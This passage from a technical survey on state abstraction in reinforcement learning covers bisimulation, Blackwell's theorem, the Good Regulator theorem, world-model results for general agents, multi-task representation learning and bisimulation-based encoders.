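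This kind of failure can happen only when actions have random outcomes. Suppose each action has only one possible result in each state, and both partitions are consistent. If two states share a group in both partitions, taking the same action in each leads to next states that also share a group in both, so the common refinement is consistent too. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns studied deterministic machines, whose next state depends only on the current state and the input. *Closed Partition Lattice and Machine Decomposition* (2002) explains that they used consistent partitions to split a machine into smaller components.

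The lamp in the grid is random too, so adding one goal is enough to cause the problem there. Goal D gives a reward of 1 for pressing if the lamp is on and the agent is outside the middle row, or if the lamp is off and the agent is inside it. Pressing otherwise gives −1. On its own, goal D needs only two groups of nine states, one for each reward, because the lamp's random next state makes the agent equally likely to enter either group. Goal C also needs two groups. The common refinement of the two partitions has four groups, which record the lamp and whether the agent is in the middle row. But moving up leads into the middle row from the bottom row and not from the top, so a bisimulation for both goals needs six groups to record the lamp and all three rows.

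Two of the ten groupings that Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup list are a more extreme case, which they do not discuss. Both groupings merge the first two states, but the only grouping on the list that preserves every distinction made by either is the one that keeps all eight states apart. Combining the two therefore separates a pair of states that both had merged.

Merging all the states that either of two consistent partitions merges, along with any others that this links together, always produces a consistent partition. Each feature therefore has a single coarsest consistent refinement. Rosas and colleagues call the set of self-contained groupings a "sublattice" of all groupings, but a sublattice in the strict sense must also contain the common refinement of any two of its members, and in the two-bit environment this set does not.

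The problem does not arise if the agent pursues only one goal at a time. A planner that used the common refinement would treat s₁ and s₂ as a single state that leads to each pair of bits with probability 1/4, and would correctly calculate a value of γ under either goal. More generally, any partition finer than a bisimulation for some goal is safe for planning towards that goal, because averaging within groups does not affect anything the goal depends on. The planner goes wrong only when both rewards count at once, since it would value both starting states at 1.5γ. Determining what an agent must keep therefore requires knowing both its possible goals and whether it may have to pursue several of them together.

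### Blackwell's theorem

Much of the difficulty so far comes from having to predict many steps ahead. Statisticians and economists have studied a simpler problem, in which an agent receives one piece of information and makes one decision. Their central result, which David Blackwell proved in papers of 1951 and 1953, gives the conditions under which one source of information is better than another for every possible goal.

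Demuynck (2026), in *Informativeness and Blackwell’s theorem*, illustrates the setting with a weather forecast. The state ω is rain or sunshine, and its prior probability is p(ω). The forecast is a signal x, which occurs with probability σ(x | ω). The agent sees the signal, takes action a with probability α(a | x), and receives a utility u(a, ω) that depends on its action and on the weather. The source σ is then worth

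V(σ) = the largest value, over all rules α, of Σ p(ω) σ(x | ω) α(a | x) u(a, ω),

where the sum runs over all states, signals and actions.

A second source is a garbling of the first if someone can reproduce it by adding noise to the first. Suppose that, whether or not it rains, one forecaster is right 90% of the time and another is right 70% of the time. Reversing a random quarter of the first forecaster's predictions gives predictions that are right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. The second forecaster's predictions are therefore a garbling of the first's.

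Blackwell's theorem is that three statements about sources σ and σ′ are equivalent:

1. σ′ is a garbling of σ.
2. Any behaviour that is possible with σ′ is also possible with σ, where a behaviour means the probability of each action in each state.
3. For every prior and every utility function, σ is worth at least as much as σ′.

The first statement implies the second because an agent with σ can add the noise itself and then act as it would with σ′. The second implies the third because extra options cannot lower the best result.

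To derive the first statement from the third, suppose that σ′ is not a garbling of σ. Let each action consist of naming one of the signals of σ′. An agent with σ′ can name the signal it sees, but an agent with only σ cannot produce the same behaviour, since that would make σ′ a garbling of σ. Each behaviour corresponds to a point with one coordinate for each pair of action and state. The behaviours possible with σ form a closed set without dents or holes, because an agent can mix any two of them at random. The behaviour that requires σ′ is a point outside this set, so a flat surface can separate the two. The coefficients of that surface's equation assign a number to each action in each state. With these numbers as utilities and all states equally likely, σ′ is worth more than σ, which contradicts the third statement.

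De Oliveira (2018), in *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams*, gave a simple proof of the theorem that extends to information that arrives over time. Perez-Richet (2017), in *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem*, showed that the result still holds if the prior and the available actions are fixed and only the utility function varies. Two agents with the same beliefs and options can therefore disagree about which information is better solely because their goals differ.

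Many pairs of sources cannot be ranked. A third forecaster might predict rain before every rainy day but also before half of the sunny days. Someone whose equipment a single shower would ruin should prefer this forecaster to the one who is right 90% of the time, but someone deciding whether to pack a picnic should not. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, noted that when there are two states, such comparisons depend only on the two kinds of error.

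### What the theorem implies for partitions

A partition gives an agent noiseless information about which group contains the current state. Partition B is a garbling of partition A exactly when A refines B. By Blackwell's theorem, A is therefore at least as good as B for every agent only if A refines B. Otherwise, A groups together two states that B separates, and an agent using A will sometimes fail if its goal is to name the current state's group in B.

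One partition of the states is at least as good as another for every goal only if it reveals everything the other reveals. Two different partitions with the same number of groups never meet this condition, so each is worse than the other for some goal. When the partitions differ, carrying more information is necessary but not sufficient. With all 18 states of the grid equally likely, the agent's square carries about 3.17 bits of information and the lamp carries one, but an agent that has to say whether the lamp is on should choose the lamp. *Natural Abstraction* (paulom, 2023) describes the situation as close in spirit to a "no-free-lunch" theorem.

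The utility function in Blackwell's proof can be very strange, and the proof does not show that any real agent would have it. The theorem is therefore compatible with wide agreement among agents with a narrower range of goals.

### The Gooder Regulator theorem

The "Gooder Regulator" theorem concerns agents whose goals all depend on the same part of the world. It repairs a result by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, who argued in 1970 that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that they had proved something much weaker. In their proof, the regulator sees the system's state perfectly. It counts as a model if its output depends only on that state, so a regulator that copied its input would count as a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, add that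 researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model.

Wentworth's version has four conditions. The agent makes the best possible decisions. Its information arrives in two stages, so it must remember something from the first stage until it decides. It stores as little as it can without making worse decisions. Finally, the agent learns from the later information which of many "games" it is playing, and the games are varied enough that whenever two early observations imply different probabilities for the state of the system, the best choice differs in at least one game.

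Under these conditions, the agent's memory separates two early observations exactly when they imply different probabilities for the system's state. When the probabilities differ, some game requires different choices, so the agent must be able to tell the observations apart. Otherwise, the agent faces the same problem after either observation, whatever the game, and storing the difference would waste memory.

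The bag of two coins from the discussion of natural latents is an example. One coin lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. An agent sees five tosses of a coin drawn at random, and will later have to accept or refuse a bet about which coin it was. There are 32 possible sequences of tosses, but the probability that it was a given coin depends only on the number of heads. After three heads, the odds are 9 to 1 that the coin is the one that favours heads. After four, they are 729 to 1. A bet that wins 1 if the coin favours heads and loses 100 otherwise is worth taking after four heads but not after three. If the agent might face enough bets with different stakes, it has to remember the number of heads, which means sorting the sequences into six groups. If it will only bet at even stakes, two groups are enough, because it only needs to know which side came up more often.

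The requirement for a rich set of games is therefore an assumption about goals. The theorem parallels the earlier result about goals that depend on one feature, but applies to a single decision under uncertainty.

*Natural Abstraction* contains a new proof of the theorem and disputes part of Wentworth's interpretation. Wentworth concluded that the memory must hold the probabilities themselves. According to paulom, the memory may be just a label, and the knowledge of what the label implies can be built into the agent's decision rule. If the coins landed heads 80% and 20% of the time, the agent would store the same six counts, but the odds after four heads would be only 64 to 1, and it should refuse the bet that it accepted before. Since the memory is the same in both cases, it cannot contain the odds. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly argues that the original theorem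 and Wentworth's first repair of it may help to characterise how an agent behaves, but on their own show nothing about its internal structure.

The theorem also doesn't specify what an agent should drop if it has too little memory. With room for only five groups, an agent in the coin example has to merge two of the six counts, and which two it should merge depends on the bets it expects. *Natural Abstraction* shows more generally that if goals can depend on the system in any way, no partition too small to hold everything relevant can be the best of its size for all of them.

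### A fixed amount of memory

Real agents never have enough memory to record everything, so choosing among partitions of the same size matters more than comparing them with a finer one. If the agent has enough answers to choose from, each of the more than 680 billion partitions of the grid's states is the best of its size for some single goal. For a partition with k groups, one such goal is to name the group that the state belongs to. An agent can succeed every time with that partition, but not with any other partition into k groups.

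The best partitions for a single goal can also be unrelated when they have different numbers of groups. *Natural Abstraction* gives an example in which knowing a state's group in the best three-group partition gives no information about its group in the best four-group partition.

Agents with the same goal and the same memory may even choose different abstractions. In another of paulom's examples, an agent can try to open a safe with a five-bit password, but the safe explodes if the password is wrong. An agent that can only sort states into two groups can still benefit if one group is "the password is 00000" and the other is everything else, where it does nothing. If all 32 passwords are equally likely, the agent could single out any of them instead, so 32 different partitions are equally good.

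Agents with many different goals can agree on an abstraction when they share the same means of getting what they want. In this version of the problem, the state and the agent's action together determine an outcome, and goals may depend only on the outcome. One of paulom's examples works like a vending machine. It has a light with four possible colours and a display with five possible letters, which gives 20 equally likely states. Each item has one button for each colour and one for each letter. Pressing a button that doesn't match the state gets the agent nothing. A matching letter button always delivers the item, but a matching colour button fails 1% of the time.

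An agent with four groups should record the colour, which lets it get any item it wants 99% of the time. If it used the four groups to record the five letters instead, it would succeed at most 80% of the time. An agent with five groups should record the letter, which raises its success rate to 100%. Keeping the colour and using the fifth group for one of the letters would give at most 99.2%. These choices do not depend on which item the agent wants. An agent that prefers to get nothing does equally well with either partition, because it can always press a button that does not match.

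All the agents therefore agree on one partition at each of these two sizes. But the two partitions are unrelated, because every letter is equally likely with every colour. An agent that gained room for one more group would do best to replace its whole abstraction. According to *Natural Abstraction*, this example extends to a chain of any length, in which the best partition at each size is unrelated to the others.

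In a second world built by paulom, the same partition into four groups is best for every agent. With five to 13 groups, the best partition differs between agents, because each uses the extra groups to get its own favourite outcome more reliably. With 14 groups, the same partition is again best for every agent, since 14 groups are enough to distinguish everything that affects the outcome. The best partitions with five or more groups all refine the shared partition into four, and the extra groups add little to what an agent can achieve. If memory use were moderately penalised, agents with many different goals would use the same four groups or something close to them.

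### How far this applies to the actual world

Both worlds were easy to arrange because their designer chose the outcomes and the buttons. *Natural Abstraction* acknowledges that agreement is unsurprising in a world designed to produce it. The examples show that different goals can lead to the same abstraction and that goals pursued in the same surroundings can lead to different ones, but they don't show how common each kind of world is.

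Some goals share their means more than others. People who want to buy quite different things all have reason to keep track of how much money they have. A photographer waiting for the right light and a driver watching the road have less overlap in what they need to track. No one has measured how much of what agents need to know is useful for many different goals, and the answer probably differs between settings such as a stock exchange and a forest.

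Agents of different abilities may also disagree, as in the vending machine example, even if all agents of equal ability agree. Wentworth's possible answer, reported in *Natural Abstraction*, is that an agent may be able to use a summary larger than its memory, just as people can reason about the DNA that trees of one species share without memorizing the sequence. The post describes this as plausible but notes that nobody has modeled it formally, and that some concepts might be too large even to refer to in this way.

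The theorems about fixed memory also treat the states as a bare list, with no distances, separate parts or similarities between states. Wentworth's argument that information survives over distance depends on this kind of structure, and paulom names it as the most important thing to add. A theorem that combined this structure with limited memory would start from realistic facts about how parts of the world interact and show which partitions agents prefer. The existing theorems also assume that each agent finds the best decision rule and the best partition of its size, without counting the computing time this takes.

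*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) makes a more modest claim that does not depend on such a theorem. The post suggests that agents come to share abstractions when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures, just as sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar bodies from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast. The agents' agreement could be real and useful and still break down if their design or training changed.

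## Whether agents with many goals come to share an abstraction

Having many goals might lead different agents to the same abstraction. An agent with a wide variety of goals can discard little information, so two such agents may keep the same information even if they share no goals. Researchers have studied versions of this idea with theorems about general agents, neural networks that learn several tasks, and simulations of how perception evolves.

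### Reading a model off an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that an agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an internal model of the world. Such agents are an exception to the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model.

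Their environment is an MDP without a reward function or discount factor. It has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The grid with the lamp meets these conditions. A goal is a condition on what happens, such as reaching a certain state at the next step or at any later time. A goal can also be a chain of conditions that the agent must meet in order, and its depth is the number of conditions in the chain. Some goals include alternatives, and the agent succeeds by meeting any one of them.

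The agent is a policy that chooses actions based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. For some failure rate δ, its chance of achieving any goal up to depth n must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

An observer can work out the transition probabilities from this agent's choices alone. Suppose the observer wants to know how likely the lamp is to stay on when the agent presses in the centre square. The observer sets a goal with two alternatives, both of which require the agent to return to the centre square with the lamp on ten times and press each time:

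- The agent starts by moving up, and the lamp then stays on after at most r of the ten presses.
- The agent starts by moving down, and the lamp then stays on after more than r of them.

There is no time limit, so the first move affects the agent's chances only by committing it to one alternative. If r is 4, the first alternative succeeds with probability 0.38 and the second with probability 0.62, so a perfect agent moves down. If r is 5, the two probabilities are reversed, and it moves up. A switch at 5 out of 10 suggests that the lamp stays on about half the time. If the lamp stayed on with probability 0.7, the agent would switch at 7.

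For an agent with failure rate δ on goals up to depth n, Richens and colleagues proved that this kind of questioning recovers every transition probability P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The limit on the error is therefore of order 1/√n. If P is 1/2 and the agent is perfect, the limit is 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001. A perfect agent's error falls faster, in proportion to 1/n. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it does so for deep enough goals. For rare transitions, the limit can be larger than P. If P is 0.001 and the depth is 10, the limit is about 15 times P, so the agent's model may contain almost no information about that transition.

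The result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. To reach a certain state in one step, an agent needs to know which action is most likely to get it there, but not whether that probability is 90% or 9%. Richens and colleagues proved that one can't infer useful bounds on any transition probability from the choices of such an agent, even a perfect one.

The method was also tested on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and five actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

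### Randomising agents and hidden states

The original proof requires an agent that never randomises and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes both requirements. The error is still of order 1/√n, with larger constants, but the failure rate must now be below 1/2, because an agent with a failure rate of 1/2 could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

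The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that moves at random will eventually visit the right state as often as the goal requires, so the only decision that matters is its first move, which depends on the probability the observer wants to know. Such an agent may achieve its goal without being able to tell that it has.

Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. Written out in full, the goal in the lamp example lists all 1,024 possible sequences of ten results, some under one first move and the rest under the other, while Cifuentes's goals list only two sequences. For example, the agent might choose between making an outcome happen once and having it fail to happen k times in a row. If the outcome has probability 0.3, a perfect agent prefers the k failures when k is 3, because 0.7³ is about 0.34, and the single success when k is 4, because 0.7⁴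 is about 0.24. These two choices place the probability between 0.276 and 0.318.

With goals of this kind, the error is of order (log n)/n, which falls faster than 1/√n. The proof covers only agents that do not randomise.

### Which states the model describes

These theorems imply that any two agents that are good enough at deep goals must encode nearly the same transition probabilities between states, however they were built or trained. This seems to support convergence, but the theorems take the set of states as given, so they don't determine which states an agent has to distinguish.

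The grid can be described as 18 states, nine squares or three columns, and each description meets the theorem's conditions. An agent that can achieve every deep goal about columns must encode the transition probabilities between columns, but it need not encode those between squares or full states. The theorem also applies to agents with deep goals about squares or full states, but it gives a different model for each kind of goal.

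The goals determine which of these models the agent needs. The class that Richens and colleagues use includes, for every state, the goal of reaching it, and an agent that merges states can't prepare for all of these goals. Similarly, Cifuentes points out that when states are hidden, if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent to which every state looked the same could perform perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities.

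Richens and colleagues say that they recover the environment's actual dynamics from the agent's policy, and that this does not show how the agent uses the information or what it knows in any deeper sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that different models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions.

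### Networks trained on many tasks

Experiments with neural networks come closer to testing which distinctions an agent will draw, because researchers can scramble the relevant variables before the network receives them. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, started with five latent variables, which can be thought of as a berry's properties, such as colour and shape. They converted these into a tangled pattern of activity with about 190 dimensions. They trained a second network on yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a berry is edible. Each task divided the five-dimensional space of berries in two with a flat boundary at a random angle.

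Johnston and Fusi tested what information the network had kept by fitting a linear rule to its activity in half of the space and checking whether the rule still worked in the other half. After the network was trained on one task, its activity had collapsed onto a single dimension, and most of the information that the task did not require was lost. With eight tasks, a rule for a new yes-or-no question was more than 90% accurate in the other half. With nine, a linear formula explained over 80% of the variation in the latent variables.

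Training on many tasks was not enough by itself. In another experiment, Johnston and Fusi divided the space into cells and randomly labeled each cell "yes" or "no". Networks trained on 15 such tasks did not recover the latent variables, because the tasks had almost nothing in common. But networks trained on 15 ordinary tasks still recovered the variables when they also had to learn more than 45 of the random ones.

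Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved a theorem that explains why several tasks can reveal the underlying variables. An agent receives a series of noisy observations of a point in D-dimensional space. For each task, it must report the probability that the point lies on one side of a flat boundary. If there are at least D tasks, and their boundaries face in enough different directions, any agent that reports the right probabilities must encode the best estimate of the point's position.

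The reason is that each probability reveals a distance. Suppose the agent's estimate of a position on a map has a standard error of one metre. If it reports a 50% chance that the point is north of a line, its best estimate is on the line. If it reports 84%, its best estimate is one metre north of the line. A second line running in another direction gives a second distance, and the two distances determine the agent's best estimate of the position.

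This argument depends on noise. Without it, every answer would be a certain yes or no, two tasks would divide the map into only four regions, and an agent could merge all the points in each region. Recording only the right answer resembles π*-irrelevance, which groups states by their best action, while recording how likely each answer is resembles the stricter Q*-irrelevance.

Vafidis and colleagues trained three kinds of network, including the language model architecture GPT-2, and found that the latent variables were hard to recover when there were fewer tasks than variables. Recovery improved once the number of tasks reached the number of variables, abruptly in some networks and gradually in others. The GPT-2 networks recovered the variables almost perfectly from that point on. Adding noise during training also helped, and with enough noise, three tasks worked as well as 12.

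Vafidis and colleagues suggest that different individuals come to represent the world alike because they face similar everyday tasks that together cover the underlying variables. The number of tasks required grows only in proportion to the number of variables, D. But D counts only the variables that the tasks depend on. A berry's weight would be a sixth variable, and if no task depended on it, a network could ignore it and still perform every task perfectly. Vafidis and colleagues accept this, and conclude that richer tasks produce a more detailed model of the world.

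### Goals that are common or rare

So far, every goal in the class has counted equally. In *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2018), David Abel, Dilip Arumugam, Lucas Lehnert and Michael Littman studied an agent that draws its tasks at random from a fixed distribution. The agent may merge two states if a criterion such as Q*-irrelevance holds for that pair in nearly all tasks, with probability of about 1 − δ or more, where δ is the share of tasks in which the merger may be wrong. They called the result a PAC ("probably approximately correct") abstraction.

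The agent can find such an abstraction by solving a sample of tasks and counting how often each pair of states meets the criterion. According to the theorem, ln(2/δ)/ε² tasks are enough, where ε is the allowed error in the estimated frequency. If δ and ε are both 0.1, that is 300 tasks. The average loss is then at most the loss the criterion allows in a single task, plus 3δ times the largest possible value, which is 30% of that value when δ is 0.1. Abel expects the actual loss to be smaller.

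Two agents that could face the same goals may therefore correctly use different abstractions if they expect to face those goals in different proportions. Suppose an agent in the grid receives goal A, which depends on the column, in 95% of its tasks and goal B, which depends on the row, in the other 5%. With δ at 0.1, states in the same column meet the Q* criterion often enough to merge, so the agent keeps three groups and can't tell when moving up will earn a reward under goal B. If the two goals are equally common, the agent must keep all nine squares separate.

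In one experiment that Abel describes, an agent had to reach one of three far corners in a building with four rooms. The agent could also change the colour of each cell, but the colours had no effect on anything. PAC abstractions helped the agent learn faster. In a larger building without colours, they reduced about 200 states only to about 150 and made almost no difference to learning. A hand-made abstraction that treated each room as a single state ruined the agent's performance there.

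A good abstraction can also interfere with learning. Abel gives an example where R-Max, an algorithm that normally explores efficiently, makes an unlimited number of mistakes when it uses an abstraction that would preserve good behaviour. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that the guarantees for PAC abstractions hold only in tabular settings, where the agent stores a separate entry for each state.

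### Perception and payoff

A similar dispute concerns whether evolution has given animals accurate perception. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that natural selection generally favours perception tuned to payoff (the effect on survival and reproduction) over equally complex perception tuned to the truth. On this view, perceptions are like icons on a computer screen, which are useful but look nothing like the circuits and files behind them.

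Martínez (2019), in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, rebuilt Hoffman's model to find out when this result holds. An agent sees three bananas, each with a colour between 0 (green) and 1 (black). Its visual system converts each colour into one of four ranked signals, and the agent takes a banana with the highest-ranked signal. A truthful system keeps the colours in order, so that a higher signal always means a darker banana. An interface system may give the same signal to a green banana and a black one.

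If darker bananas are always better, the best system is truthful and earns an average of 0.74 out of 1. If the payoff instead follows a bell curve that peaks at yellow, the best truthful system earns only 0.48, while the best interface system earns 0.67. The interface system does better because it gives the same signal to colours with the same payoff. It groups bananas by their value for one goal, as Q*-irrelevance groups states.

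Part of the gap comes from the rule that the agent must take the highest-ranked signal. In the truthful system, that signal must include the darkest bananas, so the agent sometimes prefers a worthless black banana to one that is still slightly green. If the agent could instead prefer a signal from the middle of the range, it would earn at least 0.56 with only three signals, ordered by colour, and a preference for colours between 0.35 and 0.65.

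Martínez's main objection is that many animals use the same perception for more than one decision. In a second model, based on a choice that bark beetles face, the agent has two responses, each better in a different context. The part of the agent that produces the signals has no information about the context, so it can't calculate which response is better. The most useful signals then carry a lot of information about the outside world, and a later stage that has information about the context chooses the response.

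*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog whose eggs survive only in moderately salty water. When laying eggs, the frog can treat water that is too salty the same as water that is too fresh. But if the most nutritious fly larvae live in fresh water, a hungry frog has to tell the two apart. To serve both goals, its perception has to track the water's actual saltiness more closely.

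Berke and colleagues tested this idea by simulating evolution with a genetic algorithm. Each agent starts with a random rule that converts resources into percepts, then chooses which resources to collect. Agents with higher total payoffs are more likely to reproduce, and their offspring combine the rules of two parents with occasional mutations. In earlier simulations with a single payoff function, interface strategies took over the population. Berke and colleagues found that as the number of independent payoff functions grew, the most successful perceptual systems became more accurate, until the difference between "interface" and accurate perception disappeared. In *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, Angelucci et al. similarly conclude that at least partly accurate perception does better in changing environments.

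Berke and colleagues argue that an animal needs to know what a thing is worth to it now. This is their answer to the possible reply that evolution could tune perception to the average of all the payoff functions. For example, someone under attack needs to know how useful a stick is as a weapon, and its average value as a weapon and as firewood is little help.

Their argument also assumes that perception is inflexible. A stick looks much the same to a person who wants to burn it and to one who wants to fight with it. If perception could change completely with each goal, an animal could use a different interface for each. In the grid, likewise, an agent that switched between separate models for goals A and B would need only 90 transition probabilities, 45 for each model, while a single model of the nine squares needs 405. Many goals therefore lead to a common abstraction only if something makes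 the agent use one representation for all of them. Vafidis and colleagues similarly argue that a neural network's tasks must constrain its representation at the same time.

In 2012, Hoffman and Manish Singh considered the possibility of several payoff functions. According to Berke and colleagues, they saw "no principled reason why" this would produce accurate perception, but left the question open until someone had modelled it. Berke and colleagues found no such model in Hoffman's later work. *Fusions of Consciousness* (2023) repeats the claim that evolutionary mathematics contradicts the idea that seeing the truth makes an animal fitter. *Interfacing consciousness* (2024) gives the general reason, citing *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* by Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020). Payoffs depend on the animal, its condition and its action as well as on the world, so a typical payoff function doesn't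 preserve the world's structure.

This doesn't adequately answer the argument from many goals, because several payoff functions together can preserve distinctions that none of them preserves alone. Suppose one payoff follows a bell curve peaking at 0.3 and another follows one peaking at 0.7. The first payoff is the same at 0.2 and 0.4, and the second is the same at 0.6 and 0.8. But no two values give the same pair of payoffs, so an animal that needs to know both payoffs exactly can't merge any values.

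Hoffman has a better defence against the broader conclusion that perception shows the world as it is. All these simulations start with a quantity, such as colour or saltiness, that the modeller has put in the simulated world. They show that agents with enough goals will keep track of it, but they can't show that the real world is made of such quantities. Hoffman doubts that even space and time exist independently of observers. He and Chetan Prakash do accept in *Objects of consciousness* (2014) that perception carries information about fitness, and that fitness can count as an aspect of objective reality.

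### How broad the goals must be

The breadth of a set of goals depends on which states the goals distinguish, either directly or through the steps needed to achieve them, rather than on how many goals there are. When Abel tested PAC abstractions in a simple grid with 30 possible goals, all in the top row, the abstractions greatly sped up learning because so many states could be merged. In the building with four rooms and no colours, three possible goals were enough to prevent most merging. Two well-chosen goals made the frog's perception more accurate, but a hundred goals that all concerned fresh water might not have.

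An agent with many goals may also fail to find the abstraction that would serve it best. *Dynamic Control Under Changing Goals* reports two experiments on people whose goals changed. The participants did not build causal representations of a dynamic environment, even though the experiments varied how much such knowledge would help.

Whether agents come to share an abstraction also depends on where their goals come from. Richens and colleagues chose goals about individual states, and Johnston and Fusi chose tasks that depended on five variables. An animal's goals come from its body and surroundings, and an artificial agent's come largely from the people who train it. Agents may share an abstraction because their goals have a common origin, even if the environment would also have supported other abstractions. A designer could train two agents in the grid on a thousand different goals about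 where to move, and both could learn to distinguish the nine squares and ignore the lamp. Adding goal C to only one agent's training would give that agent a reason to keep track of the lamp, and the two would no longer share an abstraction.

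## What trained agents and people keep, and what happens when the goal changes

The three views lead to different expectations about trained agents. Researchers test these either by changing the goal and seeing whether the agent's old representation still works for the new one, or by keeping the goal fixed and measuring what information the representation contains.

### Networks trained on one reward

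An agent that sees through a camera usually has an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The rest of the agent chooses actions using only this list. If the encoder gives two images the same list, it has merged them, as a state abstraction merges two states.

Many encoders learn by reconstructing the image from the list of numbers they produce, which forces them to store the background. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020) introduced deep bisimulation for control (DBC), which skips this step. DBC adjusts the encoder until the distance between two images' lists matches an estimate of the bisimulation distance between their states.

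A common test of such methods plays natural videos behind a simulated robot. The video doesn't affect the reward, so the encoder should give a pose the same list whatever is playing behind it. The paper that introduced DBC also reports a test with new rewards. An encoder was trained on the task of making a two-legged figure walk, then frozen and used to train agents to stand and to run. The rewards for walking and running depend on the figure's posture and speed, and the reward for standing depends on posture alone, so training for walking already favors keeping the information the other two tasks need. The test does not show what happens when a new goal depends on information that was irrelevant to the original reward.

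DBC has done badly in harder tests. Freed and colleagues ran it on six tasks in which the background video, the robot's colour and the camera angle all changed. It averaged 68 out of a possible 1,000, while their own variational method averaged 701.

Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning*, looked for the source of the gains reported in earlier papers. They compared DBC and four related methods with simpler agents on 370 combinations of task and noise. Besides the return, they measured how well each encoder filtered out the noise. They also trained some encoders on the distances alone, to separate the effect of the distances from that of the methods' other training signals.

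On their own, the distances brought only a marginal benefit. The best method on numerical observations succeeded mostly because it predicted its own next representation and rescaled its features. Two agents that used no distances were strong competitors. Grayscale videos, the usual distraction in earlier work, barely made the tasks harder.

These results are evidence against one way of approximating bisimulation, but not against using reward to decide what to keep. DeepMDP, one of the two strong competitors, learns to predict its rewards and its own next representation, which correspond to the two conditions in the definition of bisimulation. The comparison also can't distinguish the reward view from the control view. In the class of problems that Luo and colleagues study, the noise changes by itself and never affects the reward, so an agent that kept only what it could control would also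 discard the noise.

Learned distances can also merge states that an agent needs to separate. Many methods compare states only under the agent's current policy, so every distance is zero if the agent never receives a reward under that policy. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* that the encoder may then give all states the same list of numbers.

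Liang and colleagues replace the actual rewards with noisy predictions, which keeps the average distance between states above zero. Agents with this change explored better than earlier agents in simulated robot manipulation and in mazes. But where no reward arrives, the states stay apart because of the predictor's uncertainty rather than the goal.

Averaging over a policy's actions causes a different problem, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) illustrate with two states in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. In both states, the agent takes action 0 half the time and gets no reward. The other half, it takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and either action gives a reward of 1. Both states have an average reward of 1/2 and the same future, so the distance between them is zero even though the agent behaves differently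 in them.

The proposed correction compares the rewards of every pair of actions and then averages the differences, which gives 1/2. It also gives 1/2 when it compares either state with itself, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Agents using it still learned better policies on simulated control tasks.

### A target the agent cannot move

One task that Freed and colleagues used, *Reacher-easy*, does bear on the choice between the reward view and the control view. A jointed arm has to reach a target that appears in a random place. The arm cannot move the target, and the target does not affect how the arm moves, so the target's position is not control-relevant. But the reward depends on it, as goal C depends on the lamp.

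The variational method scored 930 on this task, and a simplified version scored 925. The best of the other methods scored 598, and DBC scored 89. Freed and colleagues suggest that many of these methods store mainly what the agent's actions affect, and so store too little about the target. Their own method has to store the target because the agent needs it to predict the reward. This hypothesis fits the reward view better than the control view.

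The representation was also coarser than a full description of the arm and target. When Freed and colleagues looked up the images with the most similar lists, the backgrounds differed but the arm was in the same position relative to the target. In some cases, the arm and target were rotated together about the arm's base. This rotation does not change the best sequence of actions, and the encoder had learned to treat such arrangements alike.

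A second set of experiments measured how much of the background an encoder kept. A robot arm had to lift a cube or turn a tap in front of one of 88 indoor scenes. For each image, Freed and colleagues found the five images from other episodes with the most similar representations and checked how many showed the same scene. If an encoder ignored the background, about 1% would match. With their method, 8% matched for the cube and 6% for the tap. With DreamerV3, which learns by reconstructing images, 41% matched for both.

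DreamerV3 kept the background and still did the tasks well when its network was large enough. A version with 10.5 million learned parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) scored about as well as the variational method, which had 3.3 million. A version with 0.7 million parameters did much worse, especially with the tap, where it scored 105 instead of 851. Discarding the background therefore saved capacity, as the reward view predicts.

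Freed and colleagues state that their representation must be relearned when the reward changes, because information discarded for one task may be essential to another. They did not measure how long relearning takes. They contrast their approach with DreamerV4, which learns a general representation from unlabelled video before it receives a task, but needs a much larger model and far more data. Bastankhah and colleagues' maze experiment also suggests that information can be lost this way. Their bisimulation network lost most of its sensitivity to a coordinate once the reward no longer depended on it.

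### Carrying an abstraction to new tasks

An agent may not need to relearn everything when its goal changes, because a grouping of states contains neither rewards nor transition probabilities. Lehnert and colleagues used this fact to compare reward-predictive abstractions, which let an agent predict the rewards of any plan, with reward-maximizing ones, which only have to let it get as much reward as possible.

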